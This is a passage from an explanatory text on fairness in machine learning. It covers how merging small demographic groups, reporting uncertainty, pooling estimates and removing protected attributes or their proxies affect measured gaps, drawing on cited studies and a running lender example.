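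| Simulated states | Method | 95% intervals that contained the true average | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Standard | 72% | 6.3 |
| Similar | Adaptive | 93% | 13.6 |
| Dissimilar | Standard | 50% | 8.4 |
| Dissimilar | Adaptive | 93% | 13.5 |

The adaptive method gives a much more honest picture of the uncertainty, but its estimates were further from the truth, even for dissimilar states. Someone publishing a small group's average should probably prefer it. A lender that needs a single number for each applicant might do better with the standard method. (The simulated features had the same effects in every state, which favours the standard method.)

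Too much borrowing can also erase a real difference. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2026), in *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance*, analysed deaths in US intensive care units. The overall death rate was similar for white patients (9.8%) and Asian patients (9.4%), but among patients admitted with cardiac arrest it was 21% for white patients and 41% for Asian patients (11 deaths among 27 people).

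The researchers started with a model trained on white patients and estimated how far it needed adjusting for Asian patients. With a standard penalty on the adjustments, the adjustment for cardiac arrest shrank to exactly zero, as if the two groups were the same. Without a penalty, the calculation failed because there were too few deaths for 67 predictors. Their own method corrects for the effect of the penalty and for errors in the model of white patients. With it, they estimated that the odds of death after cardiac arrest were about 2.7 times as high for Asian patients as for comparable white patients, with a 95% interval from about 1.05 to 7. This estimate justifies a closer look but is far too imprecise to establish how large the difference is.

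### Merging before the validation split

Analysts often merge rare categories in the whole dataset before setting some records aside to estimate the model's error. Moscovich and Rosset (2019) showed in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that this can distort the estimate considerably, even though merging doesn't use the labels. Each record that is set aside has already counted towards its own category's total, so its category is less likely to look rare than a new applicant's.

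In their simplest example there are C equally common categories, n training records and one validation record. The analyst merges every category that occurs fewer than twice among all n + 1 records. The model predicts a category's average outcome in the training data, or the overall average for merged categories. If the outcome depends only on the category, the error works out as follows:

1. The validation record's category gets merged only if no training record shares it, which has probability (1 − 1/C)ⁿ.
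2. A new person's category gets merged if it occurs at most once among the n + 1 records, which is more likely.
3. The validation error is therefore too low, on average by (n/C) × (1 − 1/C)ⁿ, on a scale where always predicting the overall average gives an error of 1.

With 20 categories and 20 training records, the average validation error is 0.36, but the average error on new people is 0.72.

The bias can also go the other way. In a simulation with 20 categories and a cut-off of four records, its direction depended on how noisy the outcomes were and how large the validation set was. A validation record can keep its own category from being merged, and when outcomes are noisy, the average of one or two training records may be a worse prediction than the overall average.

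The bias disappears once every category has plenty of records. It would be small for the lender's four groups but could be large for a column with hundreds of occupations. Moscovich and Rosset looked at 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation for predictive models and found that seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first, three of them by filtering categories by frequency.

The solution is to choose the merges using the training records alone, apply them to the validation records, and repeat this for every split. A category that appears only in the validation records goes into "Other", as a new applicant's category would if it were missing from the training records.

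Target encoding needs the same care, and mistakes matter more because it uses the labels. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of computing the encoding on all records, including test rows, in 1,208 datasets with categorical features. This inflated the AUC by 0.021 on average, while doing the same with integer codes, which ignore the label, made almost no difference. The inflation is close to the 3% drop in AUC from reweighting in Kozodoi and colleagues' credit data, so a leak of this size could hide a drop caused by a fairness method or make it seem that the method lowers AUC when it doesn't.

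## Merging the groups for which fairness is measured

A lender can also leave the training data alone and merge Y and Z only in its fairness report. The model's predictions don't change, so every applicant gets the same decision as before. But the measured gap between groups can fall sharply, so someone who reads only the report may think the model has become fairer.

### Why merging never widens the largest gap

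Take a classifier that reproduces every label in the lender's table, so it approves 42 of the 60 people in Y and 8 of the 40 in Z. The merged group's approval rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by group size:

(60 × 70% + 40 × 20%) / 100 = 50%.

A merged group's rate is a weighted average of the original groups' rates, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. Merging therefore can't raise the highest rate overall or reduce the lowest, and the largest gap between any two groups must shrink or stay the same.

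| Groups in the report | Approval rates | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 60%, 40%, 70%, 20% | 50 |
| W, X, Other | 60%, 40%, 50% | 20 |
| W, everyone else | 60%, 43.3% | 16.7 |

The same argument works for all four fairness measures because they all compare proportions, although the weights differ. For the true positive rate, each group's weight is its number of approved applicants, which is 42 for Y and 8 for Z. If a classifier recognised all 42 in Y and none of the 8 in Z, the merged group would still have a true positive rate of 84%.

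The AUC behaves differently, because merging adds comparisons between people from different groups. Suppose a model gives everyone in Y a score of 0.7 and everyone in Z a score of 0.2. Approved and refused applicants in the same group get the same score, so both groups have an AUC of 0.5. In the merged group the AUC is 0.74, because most of the approved applicants come from Y and most of the refused ones from Z. Merging can therefore make a useless model look fairly good for "Other", and can either widen or narrow a gap in AUC.

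### What researchers did with race in COMPAS

For *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern looked at 69 publications that used the COMPAS data, in which race has six categories. They could reconstruct how 59 of them had handled race:

- 38 discarded some of the groups, most often keeping only African-American and white defendants.
- 20 kept everyone but merged groups, for example into "African-American" and "Other".
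- One kept all six categories.

Only two groups were left in 53 of the 59 publications. Apart from the one that kept every category, no publication had a separate category for Asian or Native American defendants. The survey covers work up to June 2021. A smaller check of 2023 papers found that researchers were still using mostly the same datasets and protected attributes, but it didn't cover how they grouped people.

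Simson, Fabris and Kern suspect that researchers prefer two groups because many fairness methods are then easier to use and compare. They ask authors who present a method for two groups "for notational convenience" to say whether it works for more than two.

If the lender discards Y and Z instead of merging them, the largest gap is still 20 points. The remaining figures accurately describe W and X, whereas the merged rate of 50% is far off for both Y and Z. But discarding the small groups also removes 100 people from the overall accuracy. If the lender does this before training, the model learns nothing from them, even though the lender may later use it for people like them. Merging avoids these problems, but readers who see a row labelled "Other" may think someone has checked how the model treats small groups.

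The choice of groups may also be one reason why the study's fairness rankings of models changed so much between versions of the Bank dataset. For equalized odds, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.04. The versions differed in whether age, job or marital status counted as protected and in where researchers had split age into two groups, but they also differed in the columns available to the models.

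### Gaps inside broad racial groups

The averaging result shows that merging can hide differences, but not how large they are in practice. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) measured them in 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. Patients could describe their race broadly, such as "Asian", or more specifically, such as "Asian – Chinese", which gave four broad groups and 26 finer ones. The researchers trained models to predict whether a patient would be hospitalised, would die or need intensive care, or would return within 72 hours.

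For each outcome, they calculated the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve. They then compared the standard deviation of each measure across the four broad groups with its average standard deviation across the finer groups inside them. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more within the broad groups than between them, in some cases more than twice as much.

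Small groups produce noisy figures, which could have inflated the variation within broad groups. To check, the researchers shrank the broad groups to the average size of the finer ones and repeated the comparison. The same nine combinations still showed more variation within groups. Even the smallest of the finer groups, Cuban patients, had 250 people and 779 visits.

The hospital's scheme counts Brazilian patients as white. They were hospitalised less often than white patients as a whole, and the model missed a larger share of those who were. For all three outcomes, the model performed significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for the broad group. A report with a single row for white patients would not show this difference.

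Group size didn't explain most of these differences. For hospitalisation and for death or intensive care, group size was not significantly correlated with any of the four measures. The finer groups differed in how common the outcomes were, in their symptoms and in how well particular symptoms predicted an outcome. Collecting more records from a small group would therefore help to measure the gap but might not close it.

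The study covers one hospital, so the size of the gaps may well differ elsewhere. In 92% of white patients' visits, the record gave only the broad group, which hides most of the possible variation among white patients. Still, a hospital that has the finer categories seems to have little reason to assume that its broad groups are uniform.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Even the finest recorded category may combine people whom a model treats very differently. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for such groups in chest X-rays:

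1. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart.
2. A general-purpose image model converted each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance.
3. A clustering algorithm used these numbers, together with the network's own predictions, to sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups.

The network's sensitivity (its true positive rate) ranged from 39% to 60% across 17 groups defined by recorded information such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray, and from 10% to 98% across the 15 discovered groups.

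Men with a high body mass index were overrepresented in the group with a sensitivity of 10%. Measuring sensitivity separately for each recorded category didn't reveal the problem, since it was 48% for men and 47% for people with a body mass index above 40, about the same as for everyone. Measuring accuracy didn't reveal it either, since the group's accuracy was 89%, slightly above the overall figure, because most people in the group had normal hearts.

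These ranges exaggerate the problem because the clustering uses the network's predictions. Sorting images partly by whether the network predicted an enlarged heart will produce some groups with very high sensitivity and others with very low sensitivity, even if the network performs equally well for every kind of patient. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the network also wrongly predicted an enlarged heart in 98% of the healthy patients. This was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

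The method is still useful for finding images that someone should review. It found a poorly classified group in which pacemakers were common, and the researchers retrained the network with group DRO to do better on that group. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with labels for pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, though with only 200 such images the gain could be due to chance. Several other groups had no explanation in the recorded data. Most of the explanations the researchers did find concerned how the image was taken, so the search supplements checks by race or sex but can't replace them.

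### The case for merging

Groups quickly become too small to measure once an analyst combines attributes. In a group of one person, for example, a model's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race in the data have fewer than ten patients. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 possible groups from six attributes in a European setting.

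Noise also biases the largest gap upward. If a model works equally well for every group, the true gap is zero, but the measured gap can't be negative, so chance can only make it too large. The table shows the approximate effect for 5,000 people when the model is 80% accurate for every group.

| Number of groups | People in each | Average gap between best and worst measured accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
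| 2 | 2,500 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 28 |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found this upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the largest gap and the variance across groups. An analyst comparing the gap among 40 languages with the gap among 15 age bands may conclude that language matters more, simply because the language groups are smaller.

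The variance between groups is the easiest to correct. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' figures, so subtracting an estimate of the latter corrects the bias. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and the corrected variance averages about zero.

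A confidence interval for the variance needs a second correction because the usual method, bootstrapping, adds more noise. It draws new samples at random from the existing data and recalculates the variance each time. In simulations where all groups had equal accuracy, more than 99% of the 95% intervals contained the true variance with this second correction, and none did without it.

They then tested a model trained on Adult. The true positive rate appeared to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups until they applied the corrections, after which the intervals for these differences included zero. The data are therefore insufficient to determine whether the model treats the groups equally.

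So when merging makes a gap smaller, it may partly be correcting for noise that had exaggerated the gap. But merging also removes real differences, and the lender can check how much of the gap is real. The 50-point gap in approval rates between Y and Z has a 95% interval of about 33 to 67 points. Allowing for its being the largest of six possible gaps widens the interval to about 27 to 73. Noise is therefore not a good reason to merge Y and Z in a report on approval rates, but it is a much better reason in a report on true positive rates, where Z's figure depends on eight people.

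Privacy is another reason to merge. If a report shows that a model classified all three applicants from some group as likely to default, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result. For this reason, Movva and colleagues left out diagnoses that occurred fewer than ten times in a group. This argument applies to publication, though, so a lender can merge small groups in the public version of a report and keep them separate in the version its own analysts use.

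### Why weighting gaps by group size doesn't solve the problem

Kearns and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps small groups separate but multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, so noisy figures from tiny groups have little influence. This weighting gives odd results in the lender's data.

| Group | Distance from the overall rate of 55%, in points | Share of applicants | Product |
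|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| X | 15 | 20% | 3.0 |
| Y | 15 | 6% | 0.9 |
| Z | 35 | 4% | 1.4 |

W has the smallest gap but the largest weighted gap. Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting gaps by group size sets a lower standard for small groups. If the limit on the weighted gap is 1 percentage point, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, however badly the model treats its members.

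They also argue that a fairness measure shouldn't improve just because someone drops data about groups. The largest gap fails this test, since the lender can cut it from 50 points to 20 by deleting the distinction between Y and Z. For the same reason, a company that records groups in more detail will tend to report a larger gap than a competitor that records less, even if their models are equally fair. The largest gaps of two companies are therefore comparable only if both companies use the same groups.

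### Reporting uncertainty

The most direct alternative to merging is to report each group separately, with an uncertainty interval. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's rate of favourable predictions with everyone else's. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions, it uses a standard large-sample interval. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval, which first treats all combinations of rates as equally likely, then updates this with the observed counts and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

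Z has only eight approvals, so it needs the Bayesian interval, which puts its approval rate about 21 to 46 percentage points below everyone else's. That range is wide, but it rules out equal approval rates, and a report that merged Z with other groups would have hidden the gap.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small to support any conclusion. If the model refuses half the population, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals for the difference to be significant. If the model refuses 90% of the population, even a group in which everyone is refused needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant.

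The common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points works less well than the researchers' test for both small and large groups. The researchers split COMPAS into training and test sets in 20 different ways. For one small group, the 10-point rule flagged unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while their test consistently showed too little evidence of it. For a large group in Adult, the rule did not flag a statistically significant difference because it was below the threshold.

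Confidence intervals can also be unreliable if the method used to calculate them doesn't suit small samples. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses a different method for the AUC in groups of 50 or fewer, because the usual method often gives intervals that don't contain the true value.

An interval also leaves open what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules that require a minimum level of performance for every group instead of equal performance across groups. An "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum. A "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that every group is above the minimum.

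Suppose the minimum true positive rate is 70% and the classifier recognises six of Z's eight approved applicants, or 75%. Himmelreich and colleagues' formula gives an interval of about 50% to 100%, so the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist doesn't. If the rate stayed at 75%, the pessimist would need about 200 approved applicants from Z to accept the model, which at Z's base rate means about 1,000 applicants in all. Under the optimist's rule, a model is less likely to fail when there are fewer records, a weakness similar to that of weighting by size. For decisions as serious as loans or bail, the pessimist's rule seems better because it gives the developer a reason to collect more data.

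### Pooling and borrowing

Pooled estimators use information from related groups to make the estimate for a small group less noisy. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression to the performance figures of all groups at once. The regression has a term for each attribute value, such as "female" or "over 80", and further terms for combinations of values. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data clearly support them. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 therefore relies heavily on data from other women over 80 and other Hispanic patients, while the estimate for a large group stays close to the figure measured on that group alone.

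In tests on the diabetes data and on speech recognition, this was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's figure separately, especially for small groups. It has the same drawback as smoothing. If a model performs poorly for Hispanic women over 80 for a reason that doesn't affect the related groups, six records probably won't be enough to reveal the problem. The lender has recorded only one attribute, so it also has much less to pool.

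Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, used records from outside the evaluation data. They studied a model that helped a US health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a specialised hospital. In earlier work they had merged all patients who were neither white nor Black, but they concluded that this category was of little use because it combined groups as different as Asian and American Indian patients.

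Their new method starts from an identity:

group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed cases) / (group's share of all cases).

Suppose the lender's classifier misses 110 of the 550 approved applicants, including two of the eight in Z. The overall rate is 20%, and Z's share is 1.82% of the misses and 1.45% of the approvals, which gives 25% for Z. Counting two out of eight gives the same answer, so the identity alone adds nothing. The gain comes from estimating the shares with models that use everyone's medical data. One of these models predicts which group a patient belongs to, so it can also learn from patients with no risk score or recorded outcome. (The researchers also adjust for treatment, since a transfer may have prevented the outcome that the model predicted.)

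Wastvedt and colleagues' method assumes that group membership adds no information about a patient's risk once the medical data are known. Movva and colleagues found that the same symptoms predicted outcomes differently in different groups, which makes this assumption doubtful. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their method still worked in simulations that violated the assumption, but a hospital's data could violate it in other ways.

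With 3,649 patients, the method gave a much narrower interval for Black patients, although the model had missed only 11 cases among them. For the about 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the interval ran from 0% to 100%. There were only 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and the researchers merged them with Asian patients after all.

The outside data hardly helped. The method weights outside data by how well they predict group membership in the evaluation data, and the 8,449 outside patients received a weight of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher weight would have improved only the estimate of who belongs to which group. To learn how often the model misses American Indian patients, the hospital needs more American Indian patients who have both a risk score and a known outcome.

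## Removing the protected attribute and its proxies

Deleting the protected attribute is many people's first idea for making a model fair. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses a definition from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, under which an algorithm is fair if it doesn't explicitly use any protected attribute in its decisions.

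The case for deletion rests on two premises:

1. A model that can't see an attribute can't use it.
2. A model that doesn't use an attribute doesn't discriminate.

Both premises are true in a narrow sense. Once the lender deletes the group column, two applicants with the same job, income and savings get the same score, even if they belong to different groups. But people usually expect more from a fair model, and both premises are false in a broader sense.

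Removing only the protected attribute fails because of proxies, which are features, or combinations of features, that partly reveal the attribute. The Adult dataset, for example, has a relationship column with values such as "Husband" and "Wife", so deleting the sex column hides very little. When *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) compared models trained on Adult with and without the sex column, accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions.

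The second claim fails if "discriminate" covers unequal outcomes. In the "uneven feature" data, the classifier used only job status and still approved half of W and nobody in X. Even if job status is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, deleting the attribute also changes how much weight a model gives to legitimate features.

### What happens to the other coefficients

Suppose an outcome y depends on some features x₁, x₂ and so on, and on a protected attribute a:

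y = b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ + c·a + e,

where e is random noise. An analyst drops a and fits the rest by least squares. The new coefficients follow in three steps:

1. Regress a on the remaining features: a = d₀ + Σ dⱼxⱼ + r. Least squares guarantees that the leftover r is uncorrelated with every feature.
2. Substitute this into the first equation: y = (b₀ + c·d₀) + Σ (bⱼ + c·dⱼ)xⱼ + (c·r + e).
3. The last bracket is uncorrelated with the features, so this is the equation that least squares will find without a.

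The coefficient on a proxy z therefore changes by c·d_z, where c is the coefficient on the attribute a and d_z is the coefficient on z in the regression of a on the remaining features. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if c or d_z is zero, and collecting more records doesn't reduce it.

*Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) illustrates this with an invented example in which monthly salary is 1,000 plus 100 per year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. In the example's ten records, immigrants average 4 years of education and natives 6.6. Regressing immigrant status on education gives a coefficient of −0.056, so dropping ethnicity from the salary model raises the coefficient on education by −500 × −0.056 = 28, and the fitted rule becomes 602 + 128 × education.

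Her remedy is to train the model with ethnicity and then replace the ethnicity term with a constant. If that constant is the average penalty of 250, the rule becomes 750 + 100 × education. The table gives rounded averages.

| Salary rule | Immigrants | Natives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past salaries | 900 | 1,660 | 760 |
| Ethnicity dropped before training | 1,114 | 1,446 | 333 |
| Ethnicity replaced by a constant after training | 1,150 | 1,410 | 260 |

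The difference in education accounts for 260 of the gap. The other 73 under the second rule is part of the old ethnic penalty, now applied through the coefficient on education. The second rule's recommendations are lower than the third's for everyone with under 5.3 years of education, including four of the five immigrants but only one of the five natives. So keeping the attribute during training helps the disadvantaged group here, and the finished model doesn't need ethnicity as an input.

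Žliobaitė goes further and says that dropping the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. Her example doesn't support this. Dropping ethnicity leaves less than half the gap found in past salaries, though her remedy reduces it further.

The remedy also has limits. If immigrants had less work experience and the data didn't record it, the estimated penalty would include the effect of experience too. The model also needs a separate term for the attribute, which a neural network doesn't have. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) suggests the same approach for a type of model that adds up one curve per feature, where an analyst can flatten the curve for race before deployment.

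### Experiments on dropping the attribute

In *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019) trained decision trees and random forests on the Adult and German Credit datasets, with and without the protected attribute (sex in Adult, age in German Credit). They repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. Removing the attribute usually made the predictions fairer on all three of their measures, which compare groups' shares of favourable predictions, and barely affected predictive performance.

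Removing these features didn't eliminate the gap between groups. Under a common rule of thumb, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of the other group's. In the Adult training data, the rate for women is about 36% of the rate for men, and no model trained on it met the 80% rule. Most of the German Credit models did, but the ratio in that dataset was already 82%.

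The one exception to the general pattern came when the researchers discarded records until all four combinations of group and label were equally common. Removing the attribute then made predictions less fair in some cases. They suspected that proxies were the cause but left the question open. The omitted-variable result offers a more specific explanation, which the lender's records can illustrate.

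A model could score applicants from W and X using only group and job status, with each score equal to the approval rate among similar records. In the original data, 71% of people with steady jobs in W were approved, against 63% in X. The group column therefore lowers X's scores, and deleting it helps X. Kamiran and Calders' weights change these rates to 66% in W and 75% in X. The weights give both groups the same overall approval rate even though fewer people in X have steady jobs, so X must have the higher rate at each job status. The group column now raises X's scores, and deleting it removes that advantage.

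| Training data | Gap in average score, group column kept | Gap, group column deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 points | 13 points |
| Reweighted | 2 points | 11 points |

A lender that both reweights its data and deletes the group column therefore loses most of what reweighting could have achieved. (Whether it may lawfully give such a bonus is a separate question.)

Results on real policy problems are just as mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the effect of removing the protected attribute in four settings. Removal reduced disparities somewhat in school crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, but it also moderately reduced precision in the student setting. It had no effect in housing safety. In a programme for the mental health of jail inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

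### Finding proxies and dropping them too

If proxies are the problem, they can be deleted too. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the term "suppression" for removing the protected attribute along with every feature that correlates highly with it.

Removing proxies first requires deciding which features count as proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes institutions that keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and points out that there is no good way to set thresholds for "low", "medium" and "high" that work across demographic groups. It also distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that together reveal the protected attribute.

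Checking one column at a time finds only features that are proxies on their own. Suppose everyone in group X is either a tenant in the north of a city or a homeowner in the south, and everyone in group W is either a homeowner in the north or a tenant in the south. If the four combinations are equally common, neither housing nor district alone helps predict the group, but together they identify it perfectly. A classifier that predicts the group from all the features at once, like the one Ceccon and colleagues use to measure proxy strength, can detect such combinations.

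Deleting proxies can also backfire. Yuan, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, predicted thyroid disease from the records of 3,772 patients. They removed any of the five most important features that correlated highly with sex or age.

| Precision | All features | Without proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 98.2% | 98.2% |
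| Women | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Patients aged up to 40 | 95.4% | 93.0% |
| Patients aged 41 to 70 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Performance fell overall, and the gaps grew. In a different task, removing the protected attribute itself mostly changed performance by under 5%. Yuan and colleagues report that this tended to make performance more even across groups, but in one of their logistic regressions, which predicted length of hospital stay, the gap in recall between men and women widened from 2.2 to 3.6 points. They warn that the data are limited and that differences may not be statistically significant.

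Ceccon and colleagues got a more encouraging result in their experiments with flipped labels. They deleted the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, then the next, until a classifier could predict the attribute no better than chance. The more features they deleted, the less the flipped labels widened the gap in true positive rates.

The two studies differ in their labels. Ceccon and colleagues had falsified theirs, so a model that could identify the group learned something untrue about it. The labels in the thyroid study were diagnoses, and a feature that varies with sex or age may well be medically informative. Deleting proxies, like reweighting, therefore seems most promising when the labels are biased against the group.

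### Deleting the attribute from the records

A lender can keep the group column out of the model and still store it for fairness checks. If it deletes the column or never collects the data, it has to guess people's groups from clues such as names and addresses to run those checks.

Suppose 30% of the people a race-guessing method labels as X really belong to W, and 10% of those it labels as W really belong to X. If these errors are unrelated to approval, true approval rates of 60% for W and 40% for X will appear as 58% and 46%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 12. In practice the errors often depend on where people live and how much they earn, which makes the distortion harder to predict. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that estimates based on guessed race mix the effects of several groups, and recommends treating such audits as diagnostic tools,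 not definitive measures of discrimination.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that even if a model's predictions are independent of each person's guessed group, meaning the most likely group given their features, the predictions can still depend on the person's true group.

### Race-free risk scores in medicine

The longest-running practical dispute over removing a protected attribute concerns race in medical formulas. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean.

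The kidney formula estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood, mainly from the level of creatinine, a waste product. For about two decades, the recommended version included a race coefficient that raised the estimate for Black patients, because data suggested that Black Americans had higher creatinine levels. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, the coefficient overestimated their kidney function, which may have delayed referrals to specialists and transplants. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a US task force reviewed more than 20 alternatives and recommended a race-free equation. The task force also called for wider testing of cystatin C, another marker of kidney function.

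Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that race-free scores harm patients of all races. Let x be the patient's other characteristics, z the patient's race and U(d; x, z) the average benefit of treatment d for such patients. Then

Σ P(z | x) × max U(d; x, z) ≥ max Σ P(z | x) × U(d; x, z),

where each sum runs over z and each maximum over d. On the left, the doctor picks the best treatment for each race; on the right, one treatment for everyone with the same x. A doctor who knows z can always ignore it, so the left side can't be smaller.

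For example, suppose a drug is worth taking above a 10% risk of heart disease. Among patients with the same test results, the risk is 12% in one racial group and 6% in another of equal size. A score that leaves out race puts everyone at 9%, so nobody gets the drug, and the first group misses a treatment worth taking. If the drug were worth taking above 8%, everyone would get it, including the second group, whose risk is too low to justify it.

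Manski answers four objections:

- Race is a social category, not a biological one. He replies that a predictor only has to predict, and that doctors already use family history without knowing how much of its effect is genetic.
- Nobody has established a causal link between race and the illness. He replies that risk assessment needs association, not causation.
- Using race perpetuates inequities. He calls this unfounded if doctors choose what is best for each patient.
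- Many patients find it offensive. He understands the fear behind this, but knows of no research on how many people hold the view or whether they would give up health benefits for it.

The inequality is correct, but it depends on accurate risk estimates. If the old kidney formula overestimated Black patients' kidney function, the theorem doesn't justify using it. The argument also requires that one patient's care not affect another's, which is false for donor kidneys. And it doesn't measure how large the harm is. In the example, the untreated patients have a 12% risk and the drug becomes worthwhile at 10%, so each of them loses only a little.

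Some critics reject the framework. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes a reply that race is "not the same as every other covariate", because there is bias in how medicine records and applies it. Manski asks such critics to explain why the social benefit of leaving race out exceeds the harm to patients' care.

There is evidence both for removing race from clinical algorithms and for keeping it. In 2023, European and American respiratory societies endorsed lung function equations that average over racial groups. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites estimates that the change improved the recognition of lung disease in Black people. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied a score for colorectal cancer risk that relies on reported family history, whose quality varied by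 race. If records miss affected relatives more often in one group, "no family history" is weaker evidence of low risk in that group, and only a model that includes group membership can adjust for this. Adjusting for race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group.

*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* also keeps race as a predictor. Over three years, 35.9% of Black and 20.7% of white patients in the study had a cardiovascular event. Using the race coefficient in the fitted model, the researchers estimate that without race, the model would understate the risk of an average Black patient by about 3 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller if they refitted the model without race, because correlated features would absorb part of the effect of race.

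Better measurements could settle some of these cases. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) includes an extended model that omits race and uses waist circumference, family history of diabetes, income, insurance and access to food alongside age and weight. Manski accepts that knowing patients' DNA and environments might make race irrelevant.

The choice of label may matter more than the choice of predictors. Manski cites a guide by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that the more common fault in medical algorithms is predicting the wrong thing. They say that including race as a predictor may help if the label is right, but that an algorithm trained on a biased label will be biased whichever predictors it uses.

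### Alternatives to deleting proxies

Deleting a proxy also discards any legitimate information it contains. Other methods are designed to remove only the part related to the group, or to reduce the proxy's influence.

**Subtracting the linear part.** Correlation removal subtracts from each feature the part that a linear regression on the protected attribute predicts. For a feature x and a group indicator g (0 or 1), the new value is

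x′ = x − b(g − ḡ), with b = Cov(x, g) / Var(g),

where ḡ is the average of g. With two groups, b is simply the difference between their averages. In the salary example, this adds 1.3 years to every immigrant's education and takes 1.3 years from every native's. A regression on the adjusted values gives the correct coefficient of 100, and both groups get an average recommendation of 1,280. The method therefore also removes the gap of 260 that came from education, which makes sense only if one considers that difference unjust too.

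Every feature now has the same average in both groups, and so does any linear score computed from these features. Differences in spread remain. If incomes vary more in W than in X, a very high or very low adjusted income still suggests that a person belongs to W, and a decision tree can use that.

**Aligning the distributions.** Feldman and colleagues proposed the disparate impact remover in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). Like warping, it matches values by rank, but it moves both groups to a common distribution:

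x′ = (1 − λ)x + λ × F*⁻¹(F_g(x)).

Here F_g(x) is the person's rank within their own group, and F*⁻¹ gives the value at that rank in the common distribution. The original method uses the median of the groups' values at that rank. The repair parameter λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). Suppose the 30th-percentile income is 30,000 in W and 22,000 in X. Full repair changes both to 26,000, while λ = 0.5 changes them to 28,000 and 24,000. People keep their order within their group, so a model can still rank the stronger applicants in each group higher.

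With full repair, no single feature reveals the group, but combinations of features still can, because the method repairs each feature separately. If income and debt rise together in W but not in X, someone with a high income and little debt is still more likely to belong to X. The method also leaves the labels unchanged. Both limitations may help explain why the remover narrowed gaps by only about 5% in the credit data of Kozodoi and colleagues.

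**Down-weighting proxies.** Mittal, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) describe in *dsld* a software package that drops the protected attribute and reduces the influence of chosen proxies. In a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a person's outcome from the most similar people in the data, each feature gets a weight wⱼ in the distance between two people:

distance² = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′)².

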